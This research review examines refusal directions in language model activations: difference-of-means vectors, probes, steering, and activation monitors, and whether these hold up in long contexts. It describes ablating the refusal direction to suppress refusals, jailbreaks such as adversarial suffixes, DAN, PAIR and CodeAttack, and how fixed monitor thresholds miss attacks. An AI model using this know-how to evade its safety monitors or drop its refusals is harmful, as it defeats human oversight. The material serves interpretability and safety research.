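# How context length and token position change the internal representation of refusal in language models

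## What activations, directions and probes are

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers train the chat versions of these models to answer most requests and to refuse some, such as a request for working malware. Before the network writes the first word of its reply, the numbers it computes from a request differ depending on whether it will refuse or answer. Researchers can measure this difference, and companies have started to build safety monitors that use similar measurements. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors for cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini.

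Most of the measurements come from short prompts that contain only a single question. Models now work through very long conversations and documents. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a limit of one million tokens (word pieces), enough for several novels, for all four of the company's latest models. A signal found in a one-line prompt may not exist that deep into a text, or may not mean the same thing there.

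### One prompt through a transformer

When a user sends the request "How do I pick a lock?", software first cuts it into tokens (words or parts of words) and then wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show who is speaking. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints the template for Google's Gemma 3 models. An opening marker and the word "user" come before the request, and a closing marker comes after it. A second opening marker and the word "model" follow, and then the reply begins. A user message and the model's reply together make up a turn.

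A token position is a token's place in this sequence. Researchers count it from the start of the input or from a landmark such as the start of the reply, so position −1 is often the last token before the reply.

The network (a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models) turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through dozens of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network known as an MLP, and each part computes an update and adds it to the vector. For the token at position i, with hᵢ as its vector on entering the layer:

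h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The running vector is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, or hidden state. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, spell out, repeated addition makes the activation at any layer equal to the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have written since. (The equations leave out normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors, and the encoding of token position.)

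The MLP works on each token separately, so attention is the only route by which one token can influence another. A layer has many attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to and including the current one, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in those vectors. The resulting scores s₁, …, sᵢ go through a softmax, which turns them into weights:

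weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sᵢ))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head mixes the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream.

The sum in the denominator stops at the current token. This restriction is the causal mask. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes attention heads as taking in only the current position and earlier ones. Later text therefore cannot change an activation the model has already computed, so the activation for "lock" is the same whatever the user types next. The activation for the last token before the reply can depend on all the text so far. The context length is the number of tokens the model has before it when it computes an activation.

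That last token belongs to the template and is the same for every request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calls the template tokens after the request "post-instruction tokens" and looks for refusal there. Since the word "model" starts out with the same vector whether the user asks about lock-picking or bread, anything in its later activations that separates the two requests must have come through attention. Attention weights always add up to one, so adding another earlier token with a score of 2 to the example lowers the weight on the first token from 0.67 to 0.40, although nothing about the first token has changed. This is the simplest reason to suspect that length matters, though a trained model may well compensate for this drop.

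### Directions and what one can do with them

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector r, usually scaled to length one. Much of the work on refusal assumes that a concept can correspond to a direction, so that the activation lies further along r when the concept is more strongly present. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, as an approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples.

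The projection of an activation h on a direction r of length 1 is the dot product h·r, which measures how far along r the activation lies. With two dimensions instead of thousands, let h = (3, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). The projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of h and r, giving 2.6 / √10, or about 0.82. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between h and r. Doubling h doubles the projection but doesn't change the cosine similarity, so if activations grow or shrink in long inputs, the two measures can change differently.

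The usual way to find a refusal direction is a difference of means. Collect activations at one layer and one token position for two groups of prompts, average each group, and subtract:

d = mean(refused prompts) − mean(answered prompts), r = d / |d|

Researchers sort the prompts in different ways. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful instructions with harmless ones, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) splits prompts by whether the model refused. Models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, so the two methods may give slightly different vectors. Researchers also choose which token position to use. *Forcing a Letter* uses the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last for Llama-3.1-8B.

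Steering means changing activations while the model runs. One can add a multiple of the direction,

h' = h + αr

or remove the direction altogether,

h' = h − (h·r)r

In the example, adding with α = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the projection from 2.6 to 4.6. Removal subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose projection is 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0. The removal formula works only if r has length one. Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary target. If harmless prompts have an average projection of 1, removal pushes a harmful prompt's projection below that average. Arditi and colleagues nevertheless found that removal suppressed refusals of harmful requests and that addition produced refusals of harmless ones.

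### Probes, thresholds and errors

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as harmful intent. It has a weight vector w and a constant b. Its score for an activation h is σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the probe flags the input. An activation monitor is a system that runs probes on a deployed model's activations.

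The weight vector w serves as a direction, but it is generally not the difference of means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why with the linear discriminant, a classical method related to the usual probe. Its weights are w = Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within the groups, which measures how activations vary for reasons unrelated to the property. Suppose refused and answered prompts differ by one unit in each of two coordinates, and the unrelated variance is 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The difference of means is (1, 1), but the discriminant is (0.25, 1) because it gives less weight to the noisier coordinate. The two vectors are 31 degrees apart. The difference of means points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other, while the discriminant is better for telling the groups apart.

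At a given threshold, a probe's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. When harmful inputs are rare, even a small false positive rate can make most alarms false. With a million harmless messages and 100 harmful ones a day, a rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

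Papers often report AUROC instead, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. This definition doesn't involve a threshold, and *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that, as a result, any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged.

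This gap is serious for long conversations. Suppose three harmless prompts have projections of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, three harmful ones have 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and the threshold is 1.75. The probe classifies all six correctly. If a long context then lowers every projection by 1, AUROC is still 1, but only one harmful prompt remains above the threshold, so the false negative rate rises from zero to two thirds.

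Real detectors show shifts of this kind even without long conversations. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on four chat models. They set thresholds so that the detectors would flag 5% of a set of curated, harmless instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless messages from real users. A linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of these messages, depending on the model. MTK, which compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts, flagged 12% to 27%.

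Resetting the thresholds on real messages brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but MTK then missed most attacks in a family that appends an adversarial string to the request. On Llama-3, it caught only 0.2% of them despite an AUROC of 0.918. On Llama-2, it caught 11% at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, so most of the attacks' scores must have been just below the threshold. A high AUROC for a refusal probe late in a conversation is therefore weak evidence that a monitor with a fixed threshold would work there.

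### Three tests of stability

"Does the refusal direction survive a long context?" can mean at least three things, and they call for different experiments.

*Stable geometry* means that refitting gives the same direction. To test this, one collects refused and answered prompts again at the end of long conversations, computes a new difference of means, and takes its cosine with the old one. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore far above chance, but the two directions are still 60 degrees apart and far from identical.

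*Stable reading* means that the old direction with the old threshold still classifies correctly. Nobody refits anything; one counts the errors.

*Stable effect* means that, late in a conversation, adding the old direction still produces refusals and removing it still prevents them.

A direction can pass the geometry test and still fail the reading test. If a long context lowers every projection by the same amount, subtracting one mean from the other cancels the shift, so the refitted direction is exactly the same as before, but the old threshold no longer works. Steering might still work, since adding the vector raises the projection from its new starting point.

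Directions can also differ in geometry but have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions are distinct by cosine similarity, but steering with them produces much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much. Barez and colleagues also warn that finding one direction that steers refusal does not rule out other representations that matter. So a low cosine similarity between an early and a late direction would not prove that the early one had stopped working.

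The best-documented gap is between what a probe can read from a direction and how that direction affects the model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests directions that predict when a model will flip its answer. Removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632, clearly better than chance, had no effect, and neither did removing one at 0.710. Removing a third, at 0.778, cut the flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to set a cut-off score, but they show that a model can carry information it does not use for the behaviour in question.

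Probes can steer poorly partly because of how they are trained. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that ordinary linear probes recognised concepts with a median accuracy of 93.8% but steered poorly. Confining the probes to the parts of activation space with the most influence on later computation lowered accuracy to 90.4% but improved steering substantially, often to about the level of a difference of means. A monitor's probe may therefore be a poor steering vector even in a short prompt, so a fair test of whether a vector's effect stays stable as the context grows has to compare steering late in a conversation with steering by the same vector in a short prompt.

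A direction can also fail for both probing and steering. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation about chakras to Gemma 3. A probe that had separated true from false answers in an empty context then reversed the two for questions about chakras, and steering along a related direction pushed the model's answers the opposite way from before. The study tested directions for factuality, not refusal.

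## How the refusal direction is found and how far it is single

Most work on refusal directions builds on the procedure of Arditi and colleagues, who found a vector that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Later studies found several such vectors in the same model, some of them at right angles to each other. A study of whether a refusal direction persists through a long conversation therefore has to specify which direction it means.

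### From two sets of prompts to one vector

The harmful set contains 128 instructions from three public collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023), such as a request for a guide to cheating in online exams by hacking. The harmless set contains 128 instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose collection, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. The instructions are not matched in pairs across the two sets. The sets differ in topic and style as well as in harm, and the difference of means may partly reflect those differences in topic and style.

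Arditi and colleagues computed a difference of means for every layer and every template token after the request. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so this gives 160 candidate vectors. To choose among them they needed a quick measure of refusal. Models open their refusals with a few stock phrases, so the measure uses only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Llama-3 tends to begin with "I cannot", and for this model the probability of refusal, P, is simply the probability of the token "I". The refusal score is the log-odds:

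score = log(P / (1 − P))

A score of 0 means even odds, and 3 means a probability of about 95%.

They then tested each candidate on 32 new harmful and 32 new harmless instructions, and chose the vector whose removal gave the lowest average score on the harmful ones, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to raise the average score on harmless instructions above zero. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged. The vector also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because one from the last few layers might only encode the word "I".

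So the procedure selects a vector for its effect as well as for how well it separates the two groups. In nine of the 13 models, the chosen vector came from the last token before the reply. Its layer ranged from a quarter to just over three quarters of the way through the network. The effect of adding the vector also varied a lot. On harmless instructions, it raised the average score to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only to 0.13, about even odds, in Llama-3 70B.

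### Removal and addition as causal tests

To test whether a model needs the direction to refuse, Arditi and colleagues erased the vector at every layer and token position, then gave the models 100 harmful instructions from another collection, JailbreakBench. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these, and erasing the vector reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they added the vector at only one layer, again at every token position, and the models began to refuse ordinary Alpaca instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

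Benchmarks mostly rule out another explanation, that refusals disappear because the intervention damages the model in general. With the direction removed, scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1% on average. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was an exception, with drops of 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to what models refuse, so the direction may represent something broader than refusal. Arditi and colleagues concede that it could represent "harm" or "danger".

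In at least some models, the effect of removing the direction also depended heavily on the text before the request. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions at the start of the context, and Llama-2's default one tells the model to be safe and avoid harmful content. After removal, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of 159 harmful requests when there was no system prompt, and 22.6% with the default one. Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is a single sentence, complied with 74.8% without it and 79.2% with it. Giving Qwen the Llama-2 prompt made little difference, so the wording alone doesn't explain the gap. Across 12 system prompts, compliance averaged 30% for Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23 points, and 77% for Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, tried to reproduce the 22.6% and got zero.

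Text added after the request can also weaken the refusal signal. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues appended an adversarial suffix, a string of characters optimised to prevent refusal. At the last token, the activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless prompts. It stayed high with a random string of the same length, so the extra length was not the cause. The eight attention heads that write most strongly to the direction normally attend to the harmful request, and the suffix drew their attention away from it. This result comes from one model and one suffix.

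### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of help with crimes, of incomplete requests and of questions that treat the model as a person. The study fits each direction to 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

With so few prompts, two directions could differ by chance, so the study refitted the direction for each kind of refusal on new samples. In Gemma-2 9B, directions of the same kind had average cosines of 0.956 to 0.990. Some of the pools hold only 50 prompts, and two samples of 32 from such a pool must share at least 14, which inflates the figure. But in a further check, directions from 100 small samples of a pool of nearly 20,000 prompts still had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the whole pool. Chance therefore can't explain the gap between kinds,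 whose directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. The cosine was 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes, but only 0.13, an angle of 83 degrees, between general safety refusals and incomplete requests.

In the same study, the difference of means between harmful prompts the model refused and harmful prompts it did not refuse has a cosine similarity of only 0.47 with the standard refusal direction. When the same comparison uses only harmless prompts, the cosine similarity is about 0.10. A large part of the standard direction therefore seems to represent the contrast between harmful and harmless requests rather than the decision to refuse.

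The study tested steering on 200 prompts, 100 harmful and 100 harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At the highest steering strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever of the 11 directions the researchers added. This alone is weak evidence that the directions share a mechanism, because directions that work through different mechanisms could also make the model refuse nearly everything.

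Results at lower strengths are more informative. At a strength of 60, the direction for crimes made Gemma refuse every harmless prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47%. Yet the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless prompts) was much the same:

| Direction added to Gemma-2 9B | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
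| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 60 | 98% | 71% |

The second direction needs about twice the strength to have nearly the same effect. The one clear failure was in Qwen-7B, where adding the direction for incomplete requests left refusals at about 50%, no higher than without steering.

The directions differ more in how they make the model refuse. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, Gemma mostly answered harmful prompts by saying it didn't understand them. When steered along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, it cited its own limits as a machine every time.

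The directions' effects differ much more when they are removed than when they are added. On a mixed set of prompts that each model normally refuses, removing the direction for a single kind eliminated 0% to 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14% to 39% in Llama-3 8B and 1% to 74% in Qwen-7B. Directions fitted on a mixture of all 11 kinds averaged 46%, 38% and 35%, and the best direction in each model reached 70% to 87%. In Qwen, five random draws of the same mixture ranged from 17% to 64%, so the choice of a few dozen prompts can change the effect of removal severalfold. Part of the poor transfer may be due to keeping the layer and token position fixed within each model, whereas Arditi and colleagues picked their vector by its effect.

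### How one control can have many directions

A toy model with three dimensions shows how these findings fit together. Suppose that the later layers decide whether to refuse from the activation's projection on u = (1, 0, 0), and use the other two coordinates only to choose the wording. Take two directions of length one:

v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
v₂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

The two directions have a cosine of 0.36, so they are 69 degrees apart. Adding either one with strength α raises the projection on u by 0.6α, so both produce refusals at the same strength, but in different words. A direction with a component of only 0.3 along u needs twice the strength to raise the projection by the same amount.

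Removing v₁ works less well than adding it. If the activation is h = (5, 0, 0), its projection on v₁ is 3, and removing v₁ leaves (3.2, −2.4, 0). The projection on u drops only from 5 to 3.2. In general, adding a direction with cosine c to u has c times the full effect, but removing it takes away only c² of the signal in an activation that lies along u. For c = 0.6, these fractions are 60% and 36%. If real models work roughly like this, almost any refusal direction will work for addition, but removal requires one close to u.

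*There Is More to Refusal* finds some support for a shared component using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features from a large set, here 16,384. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, the study listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused from answered prompts. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, were on all 11 lists. The rest were more specialised, such as features for short replies that express confusion. Steering with a few of the top features reproduced the same trade-off. Randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect, so the refusals were not just a response to any change in the activations.

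### Not knowing and not being allowed

The 11 directions come from prompts on different topics, so it is unclear how much of their geometry reflects refusal rather than topic. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controls for topic with 213 sets of four similar questions. All four questions in a set might ask how to find someone's phone number. One asks about a person who doesn't exist, so the model should say that it cannot know. Another asks for a real person's private number, which the model should refuse to give for safety reasons. The other two are counterparts that the model can answer.

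In six models, Son and colleagues found a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 between the direction for knowledge refusals and the direction for safety refusals, at the layer where the two were most similar. They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line midway between them. Two directions an angle θ apart each have a projection of cos(θ/2) on that line, so the projection follows from the cosine and adds no information. Even two perpendicular directions would have projections of 0.71.

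In their tests, probes trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 81% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. So a cosine above 0.7 between two directions doesn't guarantee that one can replace the other in a monitor. Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold, so a misplaced threshold may explain some of the failure.

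Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse forms first and the reason for refusing is determined in the last layers. The component specific to knowledge refusals stays near zero through most of the network and separates the two kinds of refusal only towards the end. Adding the directions raised refusal rates strongly in a Llama model with extra refusal training, but only a little in the corresponding Gemma model. The evidence covers only clear cases, because Son and colleagues kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

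### Cones and curved surfaces

Averaging can yield only one direction per pair of prompt groups. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses optimisation to search for whole regions of directions that control refusal. The regions are concept cones, which consist of all vectors of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the basis vectors b₁ to bₖ are at right angles to each other. With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The study drew 256 vectors from each cone and tested them by removal. It found cones with up to five dimensions in every model it tried, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

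Two directions can be perpendicular without their mechanisms being separate. In the toy model, (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0) are perpendicular, yet both push equally along u. Removing one direction in an early layer may also change how strongly later layers write another. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, similarly argues in its review of this work that telling distinct mechanisms apart requires attention to nonlinear as well as linear effects.

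Still, the cones cast some doubt on a single u. Five perpendicular directions equally close to u would each have a cosine of 0.45 with it, and removing one would take away only 20% of the signal. If that is enough to stop refusals, then either the model is near its threshold, the repeated removals at each layer add up, or refusal depends on more than one projection.

Piras and colleagues object to treating refusal directions as perpendicular. They think that refusal occupies a manifold, a curved surface of low dimension within activation space, on which neighbouring directions resemble each other. To map it, they spread 16 points over the activations of harmful prompts and subtracted the mean of the harmless ones from each. Many of the 16 resulting directions were moderately or strongly aligned, though not identical. Some of this alignment is built in, because all 16 subtractions use the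 same harmless mean. For example, if that mean is at the origin, the directions to the points (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. The models' behaviour is better evidence. In all eight models tested, removing several directions together suppressed more refusals than removing one, so the single direction must miss part of what produces refusal.

### Copies across layers

Several layers also carry the signal at once. What one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and later layers can write the same direction again. This is why Arditi and colleagues removed their vector at every layer, although adding it at one layer was enough to induce refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* instead fits a separate direction for each layer.

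In Llama-3.1 8B, the most effective single vector comes from layer 12. But removing each layer's own direction at every layer except 12 suppresses refusal about as well as doing so at all 32 layers. This doesn't show that layer 12 plays no role, since the removal at layer 13 can erase most of what layer 12 added. *There Is More to Refusal* cites stronger evidence of redundancy from Prakash and colleagues, who found "hydra" features that stay inactive until earlier features are suppressed.

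A probe usually measures a single layer. If its signal weakens in a long context, the model may still refuse because of information in other layers.

### The prompts behind the directions

| Study | Harmful or refused prompts | Harmless or answered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 128 from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023 | 128 from Alpaca |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 32 per kind, from WildGuardMix, SorryBench, CoCoNot and XSTest | 32 per kind, mostly from WildGuardMix |
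| Son and colleagues | 213 knowledge and 213 safety questions, mostly machine-written | 426 matched questions |
| Piras and colleagues | 4,000 from SorryBench | 6,000 from Alpaca |
| *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* | Refused prompts from BeaverTails | Answered prompts from BeaverTails |

Almost all of these prompts are single user messages. Son and colleagues leave refusals in longer dialogues to future work. None of the results can therefore show that a refusal direction is stable over many turns.

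A fair test of context length would use the same final requests in the short and long conditions. In *There Is More to Refusal*, the direction from the large pool had a cosine of 0.96 with directions fitted on new samples from that pool, but only 0.70 with a direction fitted on XSTest, a different collection of harmful and harmless prompts, even though the context had not changed. If a researcher compared a direction from short prompts with one from the end of long conversations and got 0.70, a difference in the requests alone could explain the result.

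## Which tokens carry the refusal signal

Changing the prompts lowered the cosine between two refusal directions to 0.70, and changing the token can lower it much further. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted one refusal direction at a template token after the request and another on the first 32 tokens of the reply. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two had a cosine of 0.10 at layer 12 and 0.30 at layer 27. Part of the difference between the directions may arise because the prompt direction contrasts harmful with harmless requests, while the reply direction contrasts refusals with harmful answers. Even so, comparing a short prompt with a long conversation requires keeping both the request and the token the same.

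### The places in one chat prompt

Suppose a user sends "How do I pick a lock?" to Llama-3 8B. Five template tokens follow the question mark: a marker that closes the user's message, a marker that opens a header for the next speaker, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Counting back from the reply, the template tokens are at positions −5 to −1 and the question mark is at −6. All six tokens can attend to the whole request.

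Of the five template tokens, only the one at −1 comes right before the reply. Each of the other four is always followed by the same template token, so the model needs no information about the request to predict it. If the activations at those four tokens still differ between harmful and harmless requests, the difference can affect the reply only through later tokens that attend to them.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning between two markers before they answer, so the last token of the prompt no longer comes right before the answer. To make a Qwen model reason this way, *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) appends the opening marker and a line break to the prompt. Position −1 of the prompt is then the line break, while the last token before the answer is part of the closing marker.

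Researchers mostly choose the token by trial and error for each model. The first four rows below come from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* and the last two from *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*.

| Model | Use of the direction | Token position | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | Adding it | −2 | 20 |
| Llama-3 8B | Adding it | −2 | 16 |
| Llama-3 8B | Removing it | −5 | 12 |
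| Qwen-7B | Adding and removing it | −1 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Measuring its cosine with activations | −5 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | Measuring its cosine with activations | −1 | 16 |

For Llama-3 8B, the same study uses one token for adding the refusal signal and another for removing it. Position −5 is the marker that closes the user's message, so a reading there comes before the template names the assistant. *There Is More to Refusal* picked its tokens on short validation prompts. Nobody has shown that the same tokens would be selected at the end of a long conversation.

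### Harmfulness at the request, refusal at the template

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that chat models refuse harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request are left out. The last token of the request and the last template token can both attend to the full request, so some processing that affects refusal must happen between them.

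Zhao and colleagues sorted requests into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. They used the activations from refused harmful requests and accepted harmless requests as two reference clusters, and compared the other two groups with them. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last template token, each group was closer to the opposite cluster, so the activations there grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens and found the harmfulness pattern only at the last token of the request.

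The original refusal experiments could hardly have revealed this, because harm and refusal always coincided in their filtered test and validation sets. Arditi and colleagues had used the refusal score to remove harmful instructions that scored below zero and harmless ones that scored above zero.

Zhao and colleagues compute a difference of means at the last request token and call it the harmfulness direction. They report that its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama-2. On its own, this is weak evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts in the model, because a model could represent the same information differently at different tokens. Adding either direction also makes the models refuse harmless requests.

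A further experiment separates them better. Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The results came out as follows:

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

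The bomb request is the more informative of the two. Adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", as expected if the direction favours negative words. If it represented harm, "Certainly" should have stayed in place.

A reader of the post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The authors agreed that the refusal direction might work in a shallow way, by directly bringing out refusal words. This fits how Arditi and colleagues chose their vectors, by their effect on the first word of the reply. So a reading at the last template token may partly measure which word comes next.

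A monitor based on the harmfulness clusters can catch requests that the model fails to refuse. Such a monitor correctly classified 75% of prompts that use persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for moderation.

But measuring harmfulness at the last token of the request does not reliably detect every attack. In Llama-3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues measured projections on the harmfulness and refusal directions at layer 27 for successful jailbreak prompts. DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, left the harmfulness projection high and lowered the refusal projection. PAIR, which rewords the request, did the reverse. CodeAttack, which hides the request in program code, produced projections close to those of harmless prompts on both directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, DAN and PAIR were harder to tell apart, with moderate to high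 projections on both directions. The PAIR result is some evidence against the view that refusal at the template decides the outcome, since these prompts activated the refusal direction and still got harmful answers.

How far the two directions differ also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1 8B they are most alike around layer 12 and least alike between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen2.5 7B their cosine similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. Chua and colleagues compare five model families and list Qwen among the models in which the two directions are more entangled, which is hard to reconcile with such low cosines.

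### How much rests on the template

Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground*, argue that the safety mechanisms of chat models tend to be anchored in the template region. On harmful requests, attention shifts from the request to the template tokens, and the model then relies on the information collected at those tokens to decide whether to refuse. An attack that disturbs this information can succeed without changing what is requested. They therefore call for safety training that depends less on the template.

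A swapping experiment gives some idea of how much sits in the final token. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, took requests that contained an offensive sentence, once as a statement and once as a question. In seven cases Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused the statement but not the question. Xu and colleagues ran the statement version again and replaced some of its activations with those from the question version, at one layer at a time:

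| Activations replaced | Refusals removed, of 7 |
|---|---|
| The punctuation mark only | 0 |
| The last token of the prompt only | 4 (5 at layer 55) |
| All 22 tokens from the punctuation mark to the end | 7 |

They tried layers 51 to 55 of 64. At layer 52, swapping the 22 tokens also removed refusal in seven new cases.

The final token therefore carries a large part of the signal, but in two or three cases out of seven the model still refused after the swap, probably because the other 21 tokens kept their original activations. In the remaining layers, the last token and every token of the reply can attend to those tokens and recover the signal. The 22 tokens include the end of the request as well as the template, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The sample is also small, with fourteen cases from one model. Still, a probe at position −1 can evidently miss information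 that is enough to cause a refusal.

### The first words of the reply

Earlier work traced a model's safety to the opening words of its reply. Qi and colleagues (2024) found evidence that safety training can take shortcuts, a problem they called shallow safety alignment. *Align in Depth* (2025) likewise describes traditional safety training as often relying on the first few steps of generation. If training mostly changes how a reply begins, it does little to stop a model that has already written a compliant opening.

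That doesn't mean the activations contain no warning after this point. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 reply tokens and fitted two directions:

harmfulness in the reply = mean(harmful answers) − mean(harmless answers)

refusal in the reply = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful answers)

Chua and colleagues removed the prompt's refusal direction to get harmful answers to the same requests that the model had refused. Successful DAN and PAIR attacks had high projections on both reply directions, even where a projection at the prompt was low. They conclude that the model detects the harm while writing, but too late to change its reply.

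Two details weaken this conclusion. The plots show the projection for each type of attack at the token where it peaked, which makes finding a signal somewhere more likely. The two directions also overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.69 in Qwen at layer 27. Since the second direction runs from harmful answers to refusals, a positive cosine means that refusals lie further along the "harmfulness" direction than harmful answers do. A high harmfulness reading in a reply could therefore come from a refusal.

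Detecting refusal from the reply is easier than detecting it from the prompt, because the input then includes the model's own words. By the tenth token, an activation can reflect that the reply began with "I'm sorry". In an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, Xu used activations from early in the reply to separate refusals from harmful answers, with an AUROC of 0.960. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when the target is rare, was only 0.587.

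*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) computes its safety direction from activations at the last token of the reply. It pairs each harmful prompt with one fixed refusal and one compliant answer. Because both replies follow the same prompt, the topic of the request cannot explain the difference between them. The paper notes that with fixed refusal wording, the direction captures a contrast with this particular refusal and may not cover the ways models refuse in practice.

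### Along a reasoning trace

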